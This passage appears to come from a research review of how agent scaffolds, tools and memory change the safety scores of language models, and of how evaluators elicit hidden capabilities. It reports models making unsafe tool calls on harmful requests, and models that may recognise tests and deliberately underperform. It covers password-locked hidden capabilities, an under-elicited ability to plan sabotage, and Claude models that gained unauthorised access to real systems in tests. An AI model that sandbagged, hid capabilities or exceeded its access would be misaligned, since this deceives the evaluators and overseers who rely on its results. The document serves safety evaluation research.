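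*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used matched versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, some written for plain chat and some for a model with tools. A program checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data. Command R, a 7-billion-parameter model, made unsafe calls on only 11% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of five models. But it called a tool on only 11% of them, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Its low rate of unsafe calls therefore reflects how rarely it used tools, and a scaffold that encouraged tool use could raise that rate quickly.

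Pairing each safety test with a harmless task that needs the same skills can help show whether an agent avoids harm only because it lacks those skills. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) does this for coding agents. In the same scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the harmless tasks, but their rates of harm differed by 39.3 percentage points. Inability is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

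A scaffold can also lower an agent's refusal rate without increasing its harmful answers. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna by itself refused 46.0% of harmful requests and gave a harmful answer to 2.7%. Inside an agent called DrugAgent, it refused only 8.7%, but harmful answers fell to 1.3%. Whether the scaffold looks dangerous or slightly protective therefore depends on which rate is reported. An agent that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful answer because it failed at the task.

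A scaffold can change when an agent acts but leave its overall error rate the same. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares scaffolds on tasks in which the agent should investigate before acting. On one group of tasks, replacing a GLM model's scaffold reduced the share of runs in which the model acted too early from 66% to 29%, but raised the share in which it never acted from 1% to 37%. A safety test that counted only premature actions would show the error rate falling by more than half.

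Greater opportunity to do harm may also explain why some multi-agent systems behave worse than Gringras's average suggests. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) reports that coordination between agents increased violations of safety boundaries, and that most information-flow violations were leaks of sensitive details. Gringras's critic only discussed an answer to a benchmark question, so it had no private records to leak.

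### Showing a model its tools

The cleanest test of how tools affect refusal adds the tools in stages. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious agent tasks. They first sent the requests in plain chat, then added instructions to behave as an agent. Next they showed the models the relevant tools but told them to reply in ordinary prose, and finally they told the models to make the tool call. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

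| Model | Chat | Agent instructions | Tools shown | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
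| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

The agent instructions made little difference, but showing the tools lowered refusal in every model. The researchers repeated the test without the instruction to call tools, because it conflicted with the order to reply in prose. Refusal was still 6 to 39 points lower than in chat. Harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart fairly well from the models' internal activity, so a failure to recognise harm is unlikely to fully explain the drop.

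This design nearly separates disposition from opportunity, because the model could still have declined in words in the third stage. But the scoring also changed at that stage, from a language model judging the replies to a program looking for calls to the harmful tools. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this change and differences in wording may explain part of the gap. They also switched off reasoning modes where possible, so the result may not apply to models that deliberate before acting.

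Gupta and colleagues found a similar gap on their own requests. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe call when the model had tools. An explicit safety reminder reduced the share from 25% to 3% for Gemma-3-27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen. Newer and stronger models are also affected. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tools raised the rate at which models failed to refuse harmful requests that included images by 5.7 points on average, and from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

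A search tool could make a model's answers more harmful simply because of the text it retrieves. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) separates this from the effect of calling the tool by pasting the same text into the user's message, labelled to look like tool output. Answers were more harmful after a real call in eight of nine models, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The difference was at most 0.33 on a five-point scale, so calling the tool added only a little to the effect of the text.

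Gringras's near-zero result for ReAct does not conflict with these findings. The scaffold's three tools could not do damage, and the model used any of them in only about a quarter of the runs.

### Memories of harmless tasks

Stored experience can change conduct even if it contains nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks when they had a memory of past workflows.

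The researchers tested whether longer prompts were responsible by removing the retrieved experience and adding an equal amount of detail to the general instructions. This test used ReasoningBank's short lessons instead of the workflows. The table gives the percentage of harmful web tasks that each agent carried out.

| Model | No memory | Memory | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
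| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone therefore had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the content of the lessons was responsible, because lessons from completed tasks describe how to proceed and not when to stop. The control does not quite establish this, because it put the extra text in the general instructions and removed the block of lessons altogether. In the corruption tests described in the previous section, meaningless symbols improved ReasoningBank's ordinary performance almost as much as real lessons did. Irrelevant lessons in the same block would be a better control.

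The researchers also read the cases in which memory had turned a safe result into an unsafe one. In most of them, the lessons encouraged the agent to act. In some, memory had only restored the correct output format, so the agent could now carry out a harmful task it had previously failed at, though it may have been no more willing to do so than before. These made up at most 17% of the cases on the web tasks, but between 18% and 39% on the household tasks.

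Storing refusals as well made the agents safer, but they then refused more harmless tasks. The kind of experience stored therefore matters as much as whether the agent stores any. The change can be large. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's success rate on harmful programming requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it accumulated strategies from earlier work.

There is less evidence on reflection, and it comes from chat models without an agent loop. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), three small models paused while writing to check whether their answer was harmful. More checks generally led to fewer harmful answers, but going beyond eight helped little. The models were checking specifically for harm, so the result does not apply to a module like Reflexion's, where the model considers only why the task failed.

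### Serious misconduct

Researchers use bias, sycophancy, false answers and unnecessary refusals as proxies because they are easy to score. Gringras did not test deception, sabotage, help with weapons or hacking, so the near-zero averages for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no evidence that these scaffolds leave such behaviour unchanged. Much of the 7.3-point loss under map-reduce came from missing answer options, so the loss does not show that the scaffold makes a model more likely to deceive its users.

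Gringras cites research in which training models on sycophantic behaviour led some of them to tamper with their own rewards. That training changed the models' weights, but a scaffold does not, so a lower sycophancy score under map-reduce does not imply that the model has become more likely to tamper with its rewards.

The tool and memory experiments are closer to real harm, but most of them measure obedience to malicious requests. A module that made an agent more obedient could increase harmful compliance while making the agent less likely to deceive its operator or resist being shut down, since those acts go against instructions. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests harmful tendencies more directly by offering models simulated dangerous tools and applying pressure to use them. It reports that a model's general capability is a poor predictor of its propensity to misuse the tools. However, a model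 that recognises the simulation as a test may behave differently in real use.

Measuring rare events also takes far more runs than these ablations had. If an agent behaves well in 500 independent runs both with and without a module, the true rate of misconduct in either version could still be about 0.6%, and the module could have doubled or halved that rate without anyone noticing (see "Sample size, budgets and other conditions of a fair ablation"). Refusals also make it harder to measure what a model can do, because a model that declines a dangerous task may still be capable of it (see "Using ablations to elicit capabilities in safety evaluations").

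## Using ablations to elicit capabilities in safety evaluations

Safety evaluators need to know the best performance that people could realistically get from a model. A refusal or a poor scaffold can hide that performance, and ablations can help find the scaffold that produces it.

### Why one scaffold gives only a lower bound

As before, let v(S) be the score of an agent with the modules in S. Let C be the highest score that any realistic scaffold could get from the same model. Then, for every scaffold,

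v(S) ≤ C

and C - v(S) is the elicitation gap. Nobody can measure C directly, because that would mean trying every scaffold, including those that nobody has invented yet. Testing more scaffolds can only raise the lower bound.

A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If an agent reliably completes a dangerous task, the model can do it, however clumsy the scaffold. If the agent fails, the evaluator can't conclude that the model is incapable without a further argument that no realistic scaffold would do much better.

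METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons in its elicitation guidelines to measure a model's enhanced performance. Someone who steals or downloads a model can modify it. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the test tasks, which is harder to hide if the evaluator tries to improve the model's performance.

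The gap can be large and stay hidden for a long time. According to *The Elicitation Game* (2025), people have sometimes brought out a model's latent capabilities long after its release. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

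A measured score can also be too high, for example if the model has memorised the answers or if the evaluator reports the best score from several scaffolds. Suppose five scaffolds each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on its own sample of 100 tasks. The best score will be about 56% on average, by luck alone. The evaluator should therefore choose the scaffold on one set of tasks (the development set) and measure its performance on another (the test set).

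### Ablations as a search for the strongest agent

An ablation can show which part of the scaffold limits the score. When Fan and colleagues gave coding agents a small context window and no context management, most runs crashed before the agent found the right code. A safety test with that scaffold would have measured the window's size more than the model's ability.

Other modules suppress performance. Hu and colleagues found that adding either general subagents or context compression to a minimal agent lowered its scores, and SWE-agent did worse with a badly designed search tool than with none. An evaluator who finds such a module can remove it without knowing why it lowers performance. The evaluator also does not have to match token budgets, since a malicious user would accept a gain that came only from extra attempts. Cost still matters for judging which users could afford the strongest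 agent.

Adding and removing components in sequence also shows whether more work on the scaffold is worthwhile. If the last few changes made no measurable difference on the development set, further changes of the same kind probably won't either. But a plateau is weak evidence that the agent has reached C. In Reflexion's experiment on Rust problems, tests and reflection helped only when used together, so an evaluator who tried one module at a time would have stopped at the base model.

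### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Most of these measurements use one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. Before each action, Triframe calls the model once for strategic advice, several times to propose actions, and several more times to compare the proposals. It then executes only the highest-rated proposal.

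Critics suspected that METR's two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, understated what models can do, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex. METR tested this on its own task suite in February 2026. It had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, in each case the scaffold that looked better in preliminary results. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

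METR modified the commercial scaffolds slightly to show the agent how many tokens it had left and to retry requests that timed out. It also read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did much worse than its own. In some of these, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. A language model searched all the runs for cheating, and a person checked the ones it flagged.

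METR compared the scaffolds with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling the original results and recalculating each scaffold's time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the data favour neither. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant at the usual level, since that would require a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%. These percentages measure how often one scaffold beat the other, not by how much, so they do not prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

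Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million and found that the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The trajectories contained failures that had little to do with technical skill:

- GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report to a user who did not exist, offering further steps "if you want".
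- In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted the solution anyway.
- In a task that allowed a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code several times spent most of them through a script that did not print the results.

One failure is treating the model as an assistant to a human who will do part of the work. METR's 2024 guidelines class this as easily fixed, so it should not count against a model. METR thinks minor changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could moderately improve both commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. The experiment therefore compares the two almost as their developers supply them, and they are built mainly for people who check the work as it goes along.

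METR lists other limits. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in that scaffold, although METR doubts that it would have doubled the time horizon. Some requests timed out, and real work differs from the tasks in the suite. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also showed no major advantage for the commercial scaffolds.

Both models in the February test date from 2025, and METR expected to repeat the comparison as new models appeared. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

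### A 29-point gap on SWE-bench Verified

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) shows a much larger effect. The paper's simple scaffold, which had a shell, a Python tool and a file editor, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best public scaffold known to use that model solved 62.2%.

The simple scaffold stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens and deleted the oldest messages when the context window was full. If each turn takes two messages, one from the model and one from a tool, the agent had about 25 turns. The best public scaffolds usually allow more computation and include knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and trying again. The 29-point gap therefore combines the effects of several modules, a larger budget and tuning to the tasks. An ablation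 that lifted only the message limit would show how much of the gap comes from stopping early.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench scores for January 2026 at the two levels of elicitation, predicting 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best. The lower forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 77.8% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the two forecasts were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap was small because fewer people had tried to build good scaffolds for that benchmark. If so, a small gap between known scaffolds can mean that few people have tried to build a better one.

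### Old models and missing settings in published evaluations

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures a different kind of gap, between the main model a paper tests and the best model publicly available at the time of the test. It audits 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and compares the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median model was 10.45 points behind the best one, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

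This gap measures the age and tier of the models, not the effect of their scaffolds. Its size is uncertain because most papers do not state the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

The audit's findings on reporting are more relevant to elicitation. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Readers who don't know this, or which tools the model had, cannot tell how much better it could have done. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

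Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such shortcomings combine by compounding the estimated losses from weaker models, missing tools, poor scaffolds and other factors, which leaves about 12% of the best available performance. They acknowledge that this treats the losses as independent and that the scaffold estimate also involves a change of model. The factorial experiments suggest that independence is a poor assumption. For example, losing a tool has little effect on performance if the scaffold never made good use of it.

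### Tasks, models or scaffolds

Differences in models, tasks and scaffold quality could explain why METR found no clear effect and Pimpale and colleagues found a large one.

Newer models may depend less on the scaffold. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent was much smaller for Opus 4.5 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Liu's extra modules did less harm in stronger models (see "When modules interact: factorial designs and Shapley values"). But Starace found a 28-point gap between scaffolds on GAIA for the even newer Opus 4.7, although unequal tools and a software fault make the size of the gap uncertain. Opus 4.5 also did far better on CORE-Bench Hard with Claude Code than with the leaderboard team's scaffold, so the model's newness can't explain why Claude Code had no advantage in METR's test.

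The tasks probably matter too. Every SWE-bench task is a software repair, so a developer can build a repair procedure into the scaffold. METR's suite is more varied, so a procedure that helps with one task may waste tokens on another.

The quality of the weaker scaffold seems to be the most important difference. METR's default scaffolds had generous budgets and no obvious bottleneck, whereas the simple agent in Pimpale and colleagues' study could run out of messages. On CORE-Bench, instructions written for older models may have held Opus 4.5 back. Pass rates differed little among the three established coding scaffolds that Vats and Golev compared. These results suggest that fixing a bad scaffold can improve performance a great deal, but that switching between good general scaffolds usually makes little difference.

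No experiment has separated the three explanations. Doing so would require running an old and a new model, each with a basic and a carefully tuned scaffold, on both sets of tasks with equal budgets. METR's result is a good reason not to assume that commercial scaffolds are better, but it doesn't show that a scaffold tuned for one dangerous task wouldn't improve on ReAct.

### Elicitation protocols

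METR's guidelines turn the search for a better agent into a procedure. The evaluator starts with the best available scaffold, which must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage long tasks. The model should also have basic training in following instructions and using tools. The evaluator then reads the failed runs on the development set and sorts the failures into three kinds:

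| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off the instructions | Fixes it, even on the test set, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the development set, then accepts it on the test set |
| Tradeoff | Careful checking uses up the token budget | Chooses either treatment |

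Many of the modules in earlier sections involve tradeoffs. For example, compressing the history prevents crashes on some tasks but loses necessary details on others, so a single scaffold may understate the model's ability on both. An evaluator can use different modules for each type of task, as long as they are chosen using the development set.

Evaluators can stop work on the development set when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after the five most important. In the final report, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and that they consider their safety margin large enough. METR recommends having another team check this later by trying to get better results. A companion protocol by METR (2024) sets a token budget for each test task and gives guidance on allowing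 for the remaining elicitation gap.

If a refusal counts as a success, the final score is no longer a strict lower bound on capability, because the model might have failed the task had it agreed to try. This is cautious, which suits a safety decision, but it would distort an ablation meant to explain the agent. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

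AISI uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into the material used for tuning. They report changes that did not help as well as those that did, so colleagues do not repeat them. AISI also relates each result to the skill, expert knowledge and computing power of different malicious users. Anyone can use a simple prompt, but an amateur may not be able to afford a system of many agents, so C in effect has a different value for each type of user.

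Evaluators often remove safeguards as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company runs its cybersecurity tests without the protections in its released models, which is standard practice. Such tests carry risks. In four of them, Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting connected them to the open internet and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.

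### Elicitation in 2026 system cards

In a system card, a developer reports a model's test results and risks. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes an exercise in which expert teams used the model on difficult scientific problems. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second threshold for biological risk. But the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model, so the low scores are partly a result of the scaffold. Repeating the exercise with better tools would show how much these problems lowered the scores.

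Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol both met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also decided that Sol, unlike Astra, fell short of the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A better scaffold could overturn the finding about Sol's self-improvement, but not the cybersecurity finding.

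Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, and changing its modules might not reveal this. Anthropic looked for the problem in Claude Opus 4.6 by having a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate underperformance, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledged that one test had under-elicited Opus 4.6's ability to plan sabotage, which weakened confidence in the result.

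*The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation methods on models known to have a hidden capability. The researchers trained the models to reveal it only when given a password, then tried to bring it out by other means. METR's guidelines suggest a similar check. If a procedure misses a known capability, its failure to find one in a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### When low risk rests on limited capability

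Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against its wishes. The first claim in the argument is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do such things unnoticed. One limitation the report lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

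A simple calculation shows how much then depends on elicitation. Let c be the probability that a model has the necessary capability and h the probability of serious harm if it does:

risk = c × h

As an illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and a 10% chance that it would cause harm if it did, which gives a risk of 0.1%. If a better scaffold shows that the model does have the capability, the risk rises to 10%. If safeguards had reduced the chance of harm from a capable model to 0.1%, the risk would be only 0.1% even after this discovery. An evaluator can therefore tolerate a large elicitation gap when relying on strong safeguards, but not when relying on the model's limited capability.

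Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their agreement depends on how well Anthropic had elicited its models' capabilities.

Models may also be closer to a capability threshold than they appear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, this time from automating AI research. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

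### A capability that needs an easily added tool

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model can find security flaws in 40 finished programs without their source code. The tool in question is a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like readable code, and anyone can download one free of charge. The evaluator also tests an older model that the developer has already judged safe. The invented results give the number of programs in which each agent finds the flaw:

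| Model | No decompiler | Decompiler |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 3 |
| New model | 2 | 24 |

Removing the decompiler lowers the new model's score by 22, from 24 flaws to 2. The tool alone does not explain the higher score, because the older model finds only three flaws with the same decompiler. Subtracting the decompiler's effect on the older model gives an interaction of 22 - 2 = 20, so nearly the whole gain requires both the new model and the tool. Outsiders already have the decompiler, and releasing the new model would give them both. The evaluator may conclude that the new model can find such flaws for anyone able to connect it to the decompiler, and should use 24, not 2, as the lower bound on its capability.

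An evaluator who reported only the score obtained without the decompiler could not honestly sign METR's declaration, because there is a known, easy way to improve the result. The same applies if the tool is too dangerous to use in the test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, after its own incidents, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. That makes testing safer, but outsiders can still connect a released model to the internet, so an evaluator who tests without access needs a realistic offline substitute or a wider safety margin.

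Leaving the decompiler out of the developer's own product stops the product from carrying out the whole task by itself and may deter users who can't write a scaffold. But a customer who uses the model through an API can add the tool with a little code. Even someone limited to a chat window can run the decompiler and paste in its output, though this is slow for a large program. If the model's weights are public or stolen, the developer has no control over its tools.

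Withholding a tool offers more protection when outsiders cannot easily replace it, as with a private database or laboratory equipment. Because outsiders can easily replace the decompiler, the developer has to rely on safeguards that apply to the model wherever it runs, such as training it to refuse, or on access controls, such as checking customers' identities and monitoring their requests. The evaluator should test these safeguards and controls with the decompiler connected, because models that refuse a request in chat often comply once they have tools (see "Effects on conduct and on safety scores").
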